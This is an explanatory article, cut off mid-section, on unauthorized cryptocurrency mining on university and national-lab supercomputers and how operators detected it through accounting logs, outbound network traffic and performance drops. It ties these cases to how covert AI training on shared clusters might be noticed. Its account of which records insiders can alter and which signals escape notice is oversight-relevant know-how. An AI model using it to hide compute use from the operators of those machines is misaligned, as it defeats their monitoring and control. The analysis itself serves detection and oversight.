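# Unauthorized cryptocurrency mining on institutional supercomputers, how it was detected, and what it suggests about hidden AI training

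## What is a shared supercomputer, and why do people mine cryptocurrency on one?

Unauthorized cryptocurrency mining on supercomputers means using a research institution's machines without its permission to earn digital money. People with different kinds of access have done it, including account holders at American universities, a contractor at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and engineers at Russia's nuclear centre in Sarov. The press blamed mining for a series of break-ins at European academic computing centres in May 2020, but some of the staff who dealt with them doubt that explanation.

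Training an AI model also takes a long computation, and someone who wanted to do it secretly might use the same shared machines. The mining cases offer some evidence about who would notice and what they would notice first.

### One job and the records it leaves

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes a supercomputer as many computers connected by a very fast network. The usual term is a shared cluster, and each computer in it is a node. Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Bath, gives a typical node of 2020 as two 24-core processors with 192 gigabytes of memory. A core is the part of a processor that works through one stream of instructions. Bath's cluster had 3,000 cores, cost £1.2 million and served about 400 users, half of them students. The British national machine in Edinburgh had 120,000 cores and cost £43 million.

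The institution that runs the cluster is its operator. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a cluster into zones for access, management, computing and storage. An ordinary job uses all four zones. Suppose a climate researcher wants to run a simulation on ten nodes for a day.

The researcher first connects to a login node, the cluster's entry point, with a password or an SSH key (a cryptographic file used instead of a password). The login node normally records the account, the time and the network address the connection came from. Operators allow only light work on login nodes, such as editing files and testing code. Users share these nodes and can often see one another's commands and submitted jobs, so a colleague might notice unauthorized mining.

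Next the researcher submits a script that requests ten nodes for 24 hours. It goes to the scheduler, the program that queues everyone's jobs and assigns nodes to them. Slurm is a widely used scheduler. The manual for its accounting command, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than a hundred fields that the accounting log can hold for each job, including the user, the project account, the job's name, the nodes, the start and end times, the energy consumed, the bytes read from and written to disk, and the full command that submitted the job.

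The accounting log is good evidence of who used which nodes and for how long, but much weaker evidence of what the program was computing. The user chooses the job's name, Slurm keeps a copy of the script only if the operator has switched that option on, and the energy figure is accurate only when the job has its nodes to itself.

The simulation then starts on the compute nodes, where the hardware produces routine readings of power draw, temperature and memory use, known as telemetry. Many nodes also have a small management controller that works independently of the main processor and operating system, and administrators reach it over a separate network. The nodes exchange data with each other over the fast internal network. A simulation rarely needs to contact the outside world while it runs, so a compute node that keeps exchanging data with an unfamiliar internet address stands out if someone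 is recording traffic at the network boundary.

Finally, the simulation uses storage to read its input and save intermediate states and results, often in very large files. A ten-node job that runs for a day and leaves almost nothing on disk is unusual, but that doesn't prove anything.

Operators may keep these records without reading them. Guo and colleagues describe central servers that process logs and alert administrators, and they list "system abuse" by programs unrelated to the machine's mission as a known threat. They explain that such abuse can go unseen because operators buy clusters for speed and devote few resources to security tools, users write much of their own software, and some specialised hardware moves data between nodes in a way that bypasses the operating system's protections.

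### How institutions grant and charge computing time

To run jobs, users draw on an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time that the operator or a funding programme grants to a research project. They rarely pay for jobs. According to the University of Virginia's *Allocations and Accounts* page, only faculty there may normally request an allocation. Students need a sponsor, and everyone on a project shares the same allocation.

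TACC, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, charges by a simple formula:

service units = number of nodes × hours of running time × multiplier

The multiplier depends on the type of node and may be higher for nodes with graphics processors. With a multiplier of one, the climate simulation uses 10 × 24 = 240 units. TACC has capped startup projects on its Lonestar6 machine at 500 units, so two days of this simulation would use nearly all of a startup project's allocation. A large research project on the same machine could request up to 100,000 units, and 240 units would be easy to overlook in an allocation of that size.

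Funders add checks of their own. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* describes how researchers in the American national programme receive general credits and exchange them for time on particular machines. The programme issues half the credits at the start and half after a progress report, and each computing centre may approve, change or decline an exchange. These checks test whether the proposed project is sensible, but they do little to establish that each later job belongs to it. A miner with a real research allocation has already passed them.

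### How mining works

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin has a public ledger of payments that grows one block of transactions at a time. Computers compete to add the next block, and the winner receives newly issued coins. The competition uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a desired output to an input, so the computers have to search by trial and error.

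Take a toy hash function whose output is a whole number from 0 to 999,999, with every value equally likely. The rule is that the output must fall below a target of 1,000. A miner takes the contents of the block, attaches the number 1 and computes the hash. It comes out as 483,112, which is too high. The miner attaches 2 instead and gets 77,530, still too high, and so on. Each try succeeds with probability 1,000/1,000,000, or one in a thousand, so the expected number of tries is 1,000. In general, if the hash has N possible values and the target is T,

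expected tries = N / T

Halving the target doubles the average number of tries a miner needs. The actual number depends heavily on luck. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a miner still has about a 37% chance (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times) of failing on all of the first 1,000. Each try is independent, so a miner who has failed many times is no closer to succeeding.

Bitcoin expresses its target as a "difficulty". Multiplying the difficulty by 2³², about 4.3 billion, gives the expected number of tries per block. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) put the difficulty at 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, which means about 6.2 × 10²³ expected tries per block. The network as a whole still finds a block roughly every ten minutes, because the software resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks to hold that pace.

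Since the tries are independent, any machine can contribute. A slow computer that makes a millionth of the world's tries will win, on average, a millionth of the prizes. Machines working together don't need to exchange intermediate results, and a miner can stop and restart with almost no loss, so idle nodes on a cluster suit this work well.

A small miner's problem is the long wait for a success. Jisc's *Monero mining trends and electricity consumption, what it pays to know* (2018), a post by the incident response team for Britain's academic network, reported that a success in Monero, another cryptocurrency, took about 118 billion hashes on average, and that a high-end processor computed 300 hashes a second. At that rate, one processor would take about twelve years on average to succeed.

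Mining pools solve this problem. A pool is an outside server that hands out work to many machines and sets each a much easier target than the real one. A machine sends back every result that meets the easier target, which proves it has been working. When one of those results also meets the real target, as happens now and then, the pool collects the reward and divides it according to the work each member has shown. Members receive small, fairly regular payments instead of a rare large one.

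A pool miner therefore keeps communicating with systems outside the supercomputer. It needs new instructions whenever anyone completes a block, because work on the old block is then useless, and it has to submit results to get paid. The messages are small but continue for as long as the mining does. Jisc notes that pools had settled on a few port numbers (the numbered channels through which programs communicate), which made the traffic fairly easy to identify.

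### Why stolen computing makes inefficient mining pay

In Bitcoin's first years, an ordinary processor was good enough for mining. According to *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (2016), miners moved to graphics processors around September 2010, to reprogrammable chips around December 2011, and to chips built solely for Bitcoin in 2013. Faster machines pushed up the difficulty of mining, so an older processor earned a smaller share of the same reward. *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis* (2016) describes how graphics processors made ordinary ones unprofitable, and dedicated chips then made graphics processors irrelevant.

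*The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020) lists the most energy-efficient hardware of each generation. The table applies the paper's figures to late 2026, when a miner computing 10¹⁵ hashes a second earned about $25.70 a day, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026). The last column assumes electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Hardware and release date | Joules per trillion hashes | Electricity needed to earn $25.70 | Cost of that electricity |
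|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, 2007 | 877,193 | 21 million kWh | $2.1 million |
| Graphics processor, 2009 | 264,550 | 6.3 million kWh | $635,000 |
| Reprogrammable chip, 2011 | 43,000 | 1.0 million kWh | $103,000 |
| First Bitcoin chip, January 2013 | 9,351 | 224,000 kWh | $22,400 |
| Bitcoin chip, March 2020 | 30 | 720 kWh | $72 |

At that price even the best mining machine of 2020 now loses money, and an ordinary processor does far worse. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) gives 1 to 5 million Bitcoin hashes a second per processor core. At the upper figure, all 120,000 cores of the old Edinburgh machine would need about 33,000 years to find one block at today's difficulty. In a pool they would together earn about 1.5 cents a day. Newer cores are faster, but even cores ten times as fast would earn only about 15 cents a day.

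Monero's developers set out to avoid this. Their current hash function, RandomX, requires each attempt to run a randomly generated program and use a lot of memory. A chip that did this well would have to resemble an ordinary processor, so a specialised design gains much less. According to the RandomX design document, the developers chose this approach because ordinary processors are widespread, so more people can take part. Two security firms reviewed the algorithm. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) describes it as biased towards general-purpose processors, and Teuwen, Heitman and Grémy (2019), of Quarkslab, found only minor inconsistencies.

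A cluster can supply a much larger share of Monero's computing power than of Bitcoin's. EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) put the entire Monero network at 7.17 billion hashes a second in late October 2026. If each core manages 300 RandomX hashes a second, a cautious assumption, 120,000 cores would supply about 0.5% of the network's computing power and collect about that share of the new coins. In Bitcoin, the same cores would supply less than a billionth of the network's computing power.

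Monero is therefore the sensible choice for anyone mining on someone else's processors. People have still mined Bitcoin on supercomputers, because any revenue is profit when the institution pays for the hardware and electricity. Legitimate miners have to cover both from their revenue. A 2025 University of Cambridge survey of mining firms, covering nearly half of the world's mining, found that electricity dominated their costs.

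In *US Government Bans Professor for Mining Bitcoin with A Supercomputer* (Alexander and Cohen, 2014), Michael Taylor, a computer scientist in San Diego, says that Sequoia, then among the fastest machines in the world, could mine about $40 of Bitcoin a day while drawing 8 megawatts. The article cites an estimate of nearly $25,000 a day for its electricity. In the American case that prompted the article, a researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher still came out ahead until the universities found out, because the public funder paid for the computing.

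The chance of getting caught and the penalty that follows might deter such a person. An operator cannot rely on its machines being inefficient at mining to keep miners away.

### Three kinds of miner

The chance of getting caught depends heavily on how the miner came to have access.

An account holder, such as a student or a researcher, has permission to use the cluster but not to mine on it. The mining jobs normally pass through the scheduler under the person's own name and count against a project's allocation. Anyone who investigates can find most of what they need in the accounting log. The account holder avoids detection mainly because nobody thinks to check one job among thousands from other authorized users.

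Technical staff and contractors may also have administrator privileges. They can start programs without the scheduler, so those programs may not appear in the accounting log, and they may be able to alter other logs. Guo and colleagues warn that full control of one compute node can, in some configurations, give full control of every system in the computing zone. Colleagues would also ask these staff and contractors about a strange reading. The most useful evidence against such an insider is therefore evidence they can't reach, such as a building's electricity meter or network records that another department keeps.

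Intruders, who have no right to use the machine at all, typically log in with a stolen password or SSH key, so the logs name an innocent user. The warning signs are a login from an unusual place or at an unusual hour, or a job that the user does not recognise. Davenport points out that the operator holds only the public half of each SSH key and cannot check whether the owner has protected the private half with a passphrase. One theft can give access to several institutions, because researchers tend to collect accounts on as many clusters as they can, and a user's files may list the other machines to which that user connects. If the intruder then finds a software flaw that grants administrator privileges, the local logs become as unreliable as they are with a dishonest member of staff, and the first warning may have to come from another site.

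## How were account holders caught at American universities and at Australia's CSIRO?

In three well-known cases, the miner already had permission to use the machines. A researcher mined Bitcoin at two American supercomputing centres, someone at Harvard mined Dogecoin, and a contractor at CSIRO mined Monero and Ethereum. The researcher was an ordinary user, and the Harvard miner probably was too. The contractor worked in technical support, so he had more reason than most users to change things on the systems.

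The public record explains how the first case came to light, gives a rough idea for CSIRO, and leaves the question open for Harvard.

### One centre's alert and two further discoveries

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a US government agency that funds basic research at American colleges and universities. Its Office of Inspector General, which is independent of the agency's management, investigated the Bitcoin case. The best account is the office's *Closeout Memorandum*, an undated single page that withholds the names of the user, the two centres and the user's home university.

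One weekend, staff at one of the centres noticed unusual behaviour in the user's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and considered whether someone had broken into the account. When they contacted the user, he said he had started the processes himself as part of his research. The centre then found that the processes were mining Bitcoin.

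The memo does not identify the foreign site, which may have been a mining pool or the user's own route into the machine. In the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG SAR 50* (2014), the half-yearly report to Congress that made the case public, investigators wrote that he may have tried to hide his activity, for example by reaching one supercomputer through a "mirror site" in Europe. Either way, network activity helped give him away. The inspector general's account of how the centre found him does not mention electricity. Alexander and Cohen, who wrote about the case before the details came out, thought the electricity use would have been hard to hide, and they may be right.

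The first centre alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, which began checking the user's recent activity. One of them found more Bitcoin mining, which he had started remotely from his home and office computers in another state. Remote access is not suspicious in itself, since most users of a shared cluster log in from elsewhere. Both centres stopped everything he was running and froze his accounts and those of his whole research group, so colleagues who may have known nothing about the mining also lost access. His home university then checked his activity on its own machines and found that he had been mining Litecoin, another cryptocurrency.

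So he had mined at three institutions, and as far as the memo shows, only one of them noticed without help. The other two found the mining after they had a name to look for, which makes the search much easier. Staff can pull that person's jobs from the accounting log and ask what each one was for, without first having to decide what unauthorized work would look like among thousands of jobs. Sending the alert took the first centre almost no effort, and without it the other mining might have continued for much longer.

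It isn't clear how long he had been mining before that weekend, so we can't tell how quickly the centre caught him. He mined about 78 bitcoins, at an estimated computing cost of more than $152,000, so he must have used many nodes, gone unnoticed for a long time, or both. The memo doesn't explain why the centre discovered the mining on a weekend. The job may have stood out because the cluster was quieter, but that is a guess.

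Investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorized access to justify a prosecution, which is unsurprising because the account holder had valid accounts. They also could not establish criminal intent, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014). NSF had already suspended him from federal funding across the government during the investigation. The inspector general recommended a three-year debarment (a formal ban on receiving such funding) and recovery of the costs. The office also recommended that NSF treat the bitcoins as program income (money that a publicly funded project earns).

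NSF gave notice that it intended to debar him but then settled for a lesser penalty. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018), he agreed to an 18-month voluntary exclusion and 100 hours of community service. Alexander and Cohen's headline and that of *Professor Banned for Mining Bitcoin on NSF Supercomputers* (2014) both describe the government banning a "professor", but the inspector general's reports call him a researcher and never give his rank.

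### Why the research explanation failed

Staff at the centre had suspected that the user's account was stolen, which was the most innocent explanation, but in his first answer he confirmed that the processes were his. They still had to find out whether the processes were research, which they could do by examining the job. The job was mining Bitcoin, which did not fit his explanation.

His explanation that the program was part of his research could easily have worked if staff had taken his word for it. Staff at a supercomputing centre often see programs they don't recognise, and most of those programs are part of someone's research. But this job ran on the centre's own machines, so the centre could check his claim.

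The report to Congress contains a slightly different explanation, that he had been conducting tests on the computers. The program is weaker evidence against this explanation, because someone might run mining software as a test to keep processors fully busy. Both universities said they had not authorized him to conduct any such tests.

Permission matters because cryptocurrency is a real research field, and NSF funds some of the work. Alexander and Cohen list several examples, including a study of criminals who mine Bitcoin on other people's computers. Michael Taylor, the San Diego computer scientist who estimated Sequoia's mining income for them, had NSF support for a paper on Bitcoin hardware. He told them that the agency's interest in advancing science extends to cryptocurrencies. A mining program on a cluster is therefore not proof of misuse. Staff also need to know what the project said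 it would do with its computing time, and whether anyone agreed to the mining.

The scale of the mining also weakened his explanation that he was running a test. Checking whether mining software runs on a machine takes a few minutes, or perhaps a few hours if the test has to cover many nodes, so it is hard to see why he would need $152,000 worth of computing. The Litecoin mining at his home university weakens the explanation further because it suggests that he was mining wherever he had access.

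Someone secretly training an AI model could give the same excuse, and examining the program would be less helpful in checking it, because many approved projects train AI models. The operator would have to rely much more on whether this project had permission for this training run.

### Harvard's Odyssey cluster

On 14 February 2014, James Cuff, Harvard's assistant dean for research computing, emailed the users of the university's research computers. Someone had set up a Dogecoin mining operation on Odyssey, a cluster with about 14,000 cores, to take part in a mining contest. Cuff wrote that it was "consuming significant resources" and that the person responsible had permanently lost access to all research computing facilities. He described this as a warning to everyone else.

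The main source is *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation*, which the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson published six days later. The date of the email comes from Nextgov's *Harvard supercomputer exploited to mine Dogecoin* (2014).

Neither the Crimson's article nor the published parts of the email identify who noticed the mining, or how. Cuff and several colleagues declined to comment. His remark about significant resources might mean that heavy use of the cluster attracted attention. But staff could also have learned about the mining another way, such as a tip from another user, and worked out afterwards how much computing it had used. At least one later retelling says that unusually high electricity use alerted the university, but nothing in the Crimson's article or the quoted email supports that, so it would be a mistake to count Harvard as a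 case that power readings exposed.

Other details changed as the story spread. IBTimes UK's *Harvard University Student Caught Abusing 14,000-Core Supercomputer to Mine Dogecoins* and Nield's *Student secretly used Harvard's supercomputer to mine Dogecoin* both call the miner a student. The Crimson wrote only of "a member of the Harvard community", which could equally mean a researcher or an employee. The headline of insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014) suggests a break-in, but the punishment was loss of access, so the person presumably had an account. All these articles rely on the Crimson's story and the same email, so they are not independent evidence.

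The email also banned contests that use Harvard's machines "to examine digital currency key strength and length", which makes mining sound like a technical study. Cuff may have been joking or closing a loophole. There is no evidence that the Harvard miner claimed to be doing research.

The size of the gain is also a guess. Timothy Peterson, a Harvard postdoctoral fellow who had invested in Dogecoin, suspected that many days of mining on Odyssey that week could have earned hundreds of dollars, or perhaps thousands. A dogecoin was worth about $0.0012, so earning $1,000 would have meant mining more than 800,000. Peterson also suggested that the timing might have been attractive because investors expected the price to double soon. Miners had just produced half of all the dogecoins then planned, which triggered a cut in the reward for mining. Harvard did not publish the cost of the computing or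 how long the mining lasted.

### The contractor at CSIRO

The CSIRO case went to court, so there are firmer figures for the mining. CSIRO hired the man as a contractor in January 2018 to work on data archiving and software support, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). The job gave him access to the servers and supercomputers, and he used it to modify data on them without permission and mine cryptocurrency for himself.

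iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports what the magistrate, Erin Kennedy, told the court. The contractor had installed and run 2,903 command scripts on two supercomputers, along with a ready-made mining program. In just over a month he produced cryptocurrency worth A$9,422. If he spread the scripts evenly over that time, he ran about 90 a day. That is a lot of activity for someone to leave on a system, although a software support contractor has ordinary reasons to run scripts, and it isn't public whether these went through the scheduler.

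The police wrote that CSIRO "detected a serious impairment of its infrastructure" and reported it to them immediately. "Impairment" is also a legal term, and the main charge was unauthorized modification of data to cause impairment, so it is unclear whether the police were describing what CSIRO's staff saw or using the language of the charge.

Kennedy found no permanent impairment to CSIRO's operations, but she said that the mining had reduced the supercomputers' performance and caused a loss of productivity. The mining was most likely discovered because a member of staff, an automatic alert or a user whose jobs had slowed down picked up the drop in performance. Many people could have noticed it, since the Royal Australian Navy and a cardiac research institute also used the machines. CSIRO did not comment on the case when Information Age, an Australian technology publication, covered the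 sentencing.

Detection was fairly quick. Police searched the contractor's home in March, less than three months after he started work in January. He may have stopped mining because he left rather than because he was caught, since Information Age reports that he worked at CSIRO's Marsfield site in January and February 2018.

CSIRO went to the police and, unlike the American centre, didn't have to test a cover story. Police seized a laptop, a phone, employee ID cards and data files, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Government employee charged with using government IT systems to mine for cryptocurrency* (2019). The contractor admitted his guilt almost immediately after the search, but the legal process took another two and a half years. Police charged him in May 2019, and he pleaded guilty in February 2020. In September 2020, Kennedy sentenced him to 15 months, which he could serve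 in the community, and 300 hours of community service. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison.

The CSIRO contractor received a criminal sentence, while the American researcher, who had used computing time worth more, received an administrative agreement. The difference probably reflects the law more than the seriousness of the mining. The American investigators looked for unauthorized access and did not find enough evidence of it, because the researcher had valid accounts. The Australian offence covered unauthorized changes to data that impaired a computer, which the contractor could commit even though he was allowed to use the machines.

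### What the mining cost and what it earned

One way to compare the cases is to divide the cost of the computing by the value of the coins:

cost-to-proceeds ratio = cost of the computing / value of the cryptocurrency

At CSIRO, the computing used was worth A$76,668 and the cryptocurrency mined was worth A$9,422, a ratio of about 8.1. In the NSF case, the computing was worth $152,000 and the cryptocurrency $8,000 to $10,000, a ratio of about 15 to 19. Harvard published no figures, so we can't calculate a ratio for that case.

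The NSF ratio depends heavily on when the bitcoins are valued. At $8,000 to $10,000 for 78 coins, each was worth $103 to $128. *Professor Banned for Mining Bitcoin on NSF Supercomputers* gave a price of roughly $654 by 6 June 2014, when the press was reporting the case, so the inspector general had evidently used an earlier, lower price. The coins stayed unsold for several more years while Bitcoin's price rose. An auction eventually returned almost $820,000 to NSF, or about $10,500 per coin, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General.

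| Case | Cost of the computing | Value of the coins | Cost-to-proceeds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, at the value first reported | $152,000 | $8,000 to $10,000 | 15 to 19 |
| NSF, at the price on 6 June 2014 | $152,000 | $51,000 | 3.0 |
| NSF, at the eventual sale | $152,000 | $820,000 | 0.19 |
| CSIRO, at the value given in court | A$76,668 | A$9,422 | 8.1 |

NSF therefore got back more than five times the $152,000 that the computing had cost, because the price of bitcoin rose about a hundredfold. The supercomputer was still a poor way to get bitcoins. The researcher mined 78, while the same money would have bought between about 1,200 and 1,500 at $103 to $128 each.

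The ratios based on the earliest values are more useful for understanding detection, because those values are closest to what the miner could expect to earn at the time. These ratios are still rough, since the American figure is an estimate of what the computing time was worth, while the Australian one is CSIRO's estimate of the capacity it lost for other work, including hardware and software. The police called their version of the Australian figure a minimum. The contractor's lower ratio might reflect his choice of cryptocurrencies, since Monero suits ordinary processors, but the different ways of counting could explain it just as well.

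Still, both miners used computing worth far more than they earned. At these ratios, a miner would have had to take between $8,000 and $19,000 worth of computing to make $1,000. A miner can keep the theft small enough to escape notice, but then earns very little. The contractor was already slowing down two supercomputers when he was making roughly A$300 a day.

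## How was the mining at Russia's Sarov nuclear centre found?

Three employees of the Russian Federal Nuclear Centre mined cryptocurrency on its computers in 2017. The centre, also known as the All-Russian Research Institute of Experimental Physics, is in Sarov, a closed city about 400 kilometres east of Moscow. It produced the first Soviet nuclear weapon in 1949 and still works on nuclear weapons.

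The court material describes about five months of mining, mostly at night, on computers nobody was using. This conflicts with the popular story that engineers connected an isolated supercomputer to the internet and security staff caught them straight away. That story may be partly true, but there is little evidence for it.

### The centre's account in February 2018

The news broke on 9 February 2018. Tatiana Zalesskaya, a spokeswoman for the centre, told the Russian news agency Interfax that employees had made "an attempt to use the work computing facilities for personal ends", including mining. She said "their activities were stopped in time" and that the authorities had detained the miners. In these remarks she didn't explain how the centre had found out or mention a supercomputer. AFP's *Russians held for 'mining bitcoin' at top nuclear lab* (2018) carried her remarks in English.

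The centre's press release did not give the date of the incident or the number of people involved, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*. Nobody answered the phone at the press centre of the Federal Security Service (FSB), which handles such cases.

The centre's press service credited the centre's own security department with stopping the mining, according to *Bitcoin minings the Nuclear physics* (2018), the Russian law firm YUST's summary of a newspaper article. FSB officers then detained two engineers. The press service's claim is plausible, though it also makes the centre look good.

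Security was reportedly alerted when an employee tried to connect the supercomputer to the internet, but this detail is less directly sourced. RFE/RL's *Russian Nuclear Supercomputer 'Caught Mining Bitcoin'* attributes it to Mash, a Telegram news channel, which in turn credited the centre's press service. Zalesskaya's quoted remarks to Interfax don't include it.

Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) then repeated the story as fact, without citing a source, and described the attempted connection as completed. The difference matters because if security staff blocked the connection, the supercomputer may never have mined anything.

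According to Meduza's *The dangers of mining cryptocurrency at work* (2018), Mash also reported that two engineers faced treason charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison. The centre confirmed a criminal investigation but wouldn't specify the charges. The convictions that the press later reported were all for computer offences, and the longest prison term was a little over three years. Investigators may have considered treason charges and dropped them, but the mismatch is still a reason to be cautious about the rest of Mash's reporting.

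### What the court material adds

A much fuller account emerged in autumn 2019, when a court in Sarov sentenced the men. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) cites court materials that describe activity on unused computers, mostly at night, from May to September 2017. According to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies*, the court's press service said the three men had worked together from May 2017 and used the institute's local network to mine on unused work computers. Both descriptions come from official sources, but Interfax relayed them.

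The mining therefore went on for up to five months, compared with just over a month at CSIRO. It is hard to see how the centre stopped that "in time". Zalesskaya may have meant that security staff acted before anyone harmed the centre's secret work, or she may have been talking about a separate, later attempt. The centre, which controlled what outsiders learned until the trials, may also have made a late discovery sound like an early one.

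The public heard about the case in February 2018, but the mining may have been found earlier. It ended in September 2017, either because security staff found it then or because the men stopped for their own reasons, in which case they may have come under suspicion later.

The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) reported that the court found Denis Baykov guilty on 17 September 2019. Andrei Shatokhin and Andrei Rybkin were sentenced in October.

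| Defendant | Reported offences | Reported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Denis Baykov | Illegal access to computer information; breaking rules for operating computers | Fine of 450,000 roubles (about $7,000) |
| Andrei Shatokhin | Not reported | Four years, suspended; Meduza adds a fine of unstated size |
| Andrei Rybkin | Illegal access to computer information; breaking rules for operating computers; spreading a computer virus | Three years and three months in a penal colony, according to The Moscow Times; three years and a fine of 200,000 roubles (about $3,100), according to Meduza |

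The "three years" for Rybkin is probably rounded, since The Moscow Times quotes a court spokesperson giving the longer term. The two damage figures could also come from the same estimate. The Moscow Times gives $17,700, while Meduza gives more than a million roubles and converts one million to $15,605. At that exchange rate, $17,700 is about 1.13 million roubles. Neither report explains whether the damage figure covers electricity, wear on the machines, the cost of the investigation or something else.

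The court convicted at least two of the men of illegal access, so they had probably gone beyond the access their jobs allowed. Investigators could not establish illegal access in the American case. The virus charge is harder to interpret, because Russian law has an offence that covers malicious programs in general, and the software may not have copied itself as a virus does.

Prosecutors needed charges like these because mining itself was not a crime, as a lawyer at YUST pointed out when the story broke. He guessed that the charges might be causing property damage, which had a maximum term of five years, or interfering with critical infrastructure, which had a maximum of six.

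### Did the supercomputer mine anything?

The centre switched on the supercomputer that later made headlines in 2011. It could perform about a thousand trillion calculations a second, or one petaflop, and Russian television ranked it twelfth in the world at the time. Naked Security's *Have federal nuclear supercomputer?* (2018) roughly equates that speed with 2,000 top-end gaming computers. Many reports assumed that the miners had used it. Fox Business' *Russian nuke researchers arrested for illicit crypto-mining*, for example, said that the centre had confirmed the arrest of two employees for mining on its supercomputer.

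The best evidence that a supercomputer was involved comes from the court's press service. According to The Moscow Times, the press service told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Baykov was fined for attempting to mine Bitcoin on one of the centre's supercomputers. This official account describes an attempt, and it doesn't identify which of the centre's several supercomputers he tried to use. The newspaper mentions the petaflop machine only as background.

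The descriptions from October 2019 point to more ordinary equipment. The court material refers to unused computers, and Meduza's report specifies work computers. The Moscow Times still described the case as supercomputer mining, but nothing it quoted from the court material mentions a supercomputer. Zalesskaya's phrase, "work computing facilities", could cover anything from a desktop computer to a large cluster.

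The damage estimate gives a rough idea of how much computing power the men used. If all $17,700 was for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, they used 177,000 kilowatt-hours. That averages about 48 kilowatts over the roughly 3,700 hours from the start of May to the end of September, or around 100 kilowatts if the mining ran only at night. A few hundred office computers could draw that much. A petaflop machine of 2011 would typically have drawn a megawatt or more, so the men are unlikely to have run the whole machine every night for five months. They could have used a small part of it, or all of it for a few nights. This calculation depends on the assumption that the damage was mostly electricity.

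There is no public evidence that the petaflop supercomputer ever mined cryptocurrency. The men most likely mined on ordinary work computers, and at least one may also have tried to use a supercomputer.

It isn't certain which cryptocurrency they mined either. In February 2018, Naked Security guessed at Bitcoin, Monero or both. The court's press service later referred to Bitcoin, but by 2017 mining it on ordinary processors earned almost nothing. The men may have been mining very inefficiently, or officials and journalists may have used "Bitcoin" loosely for any cryptocurrency. There is no official figure for their proceeds, so we can't compare them with the damage, as we can in the American and Australian cases.

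### What an isolated network prevents

The centre keeps its supercomputers on a network that is cut off from the internet for security. An intruder can't log in from outside, even with a stolen password, and a program running on the network can't send anything out over the internet.

Isolation does much less to stop an employee who already has access, because that person can run an unapproved program on an isolated machine just as easily as on a connected one. Employees may also be able to carry files in and out or add an unauthorized connection. The operator has to prevent these things by other means, such as physical inspections, limits on account permissions and checks on which programs are running.

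But mining is of little use without some contact with the outside world. A pool miner has to keep exchanging messages with the pool. A solo miner has to know which block is the latest, because every new Bitcoin block must include the hash of the block before it. A solo miner who finds a valid block also has to announce it before a competitor announces one.

Carrying the data by hand would be far too slow. Bitcoin blocks arrive at random, about every ten minutes on average, so the probability that the latest block is still the latest after t minutes is

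probability = e^(−t/10)

The chance that no new Bitcoin block has been found is about 37% after ten minutes, 0.25% after an hour, and practically zero after a whole night. Monero adds a block roughly every two minutes, so the chance falls even faster. If the Sarov computers earned any coins, they must have been in regular contact with the outside world, either directly or through another machine.

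None of the reports explains how the miners connected to the internet. The "local network" in the court's account may not be the isolated network that serves the supercomputers. Large institutes often have several networks, and the work computers may have been on one with ordinary internet access. In that case the miners could have used the existing connection, and their messages would have been tiny compared with the legitimate traffic. If the work computers were isolated too, someone must have connected them to the internet.

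An unauthorized connection should be easier to spot on an isolated network, which normally has no outside connections, so security staff can treat any that appears as an alarm. The American computing centre had to notice one odd foreign connection on a machine that people routinely used from elsewhere. Staff on an isolated network still need equipment to detect outside connections, and they might miss one that bypasses the monitored part of the network.

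### What could have given the miners away

Mash's story is therefore technically plausible, and it can be made to fit the court's account. The men might have mined unnoticed on work computers for months, then set off an alarm when one of them tried to connect a supercomputer. That would explain both the five months of mining and Baykov's fine for trying to mine on a supercomputer. But this is a reconstruction, and no official has publicly described events that way.

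Staff may also have noticed the traffic between the work computers and the outside world, a routine scan may have found the malicious program behind Rybkin's conviction, or a colleague may have reported the men. A defence lawyer told state media that the men had mined for some time with software meant to avoid detection, but none of the reported court material confirms that the software existed or explains why it failed.

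Two of the more obvious warning signs, slower computers and higher electricity use, were probably weak at Sarov. The miners used idle computers, mostly at night, so few people would have noticed a slowdown like the one that probably exposed the contractor at CSIRO. No report mentions an unusual electricity reading, and an extra 100 kilowatts or so at night would be hard to pick out at a site with several supercomputers.

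## What happened to European supercomputers in May 2020, and was it mining?

In May 2020, research centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland cut their supercomputers off from users within days of one another because intruders had broken in. The press soon reported that the intruders were mining cryptocurrency. Mining took place at some academic data centres, but there is no good evidence that it was the purpose of the break-ins at the best-known machines, and the University of Edinburgh denied it outright. Nobody has publicly identified the intruders.

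### A week of shutdowns

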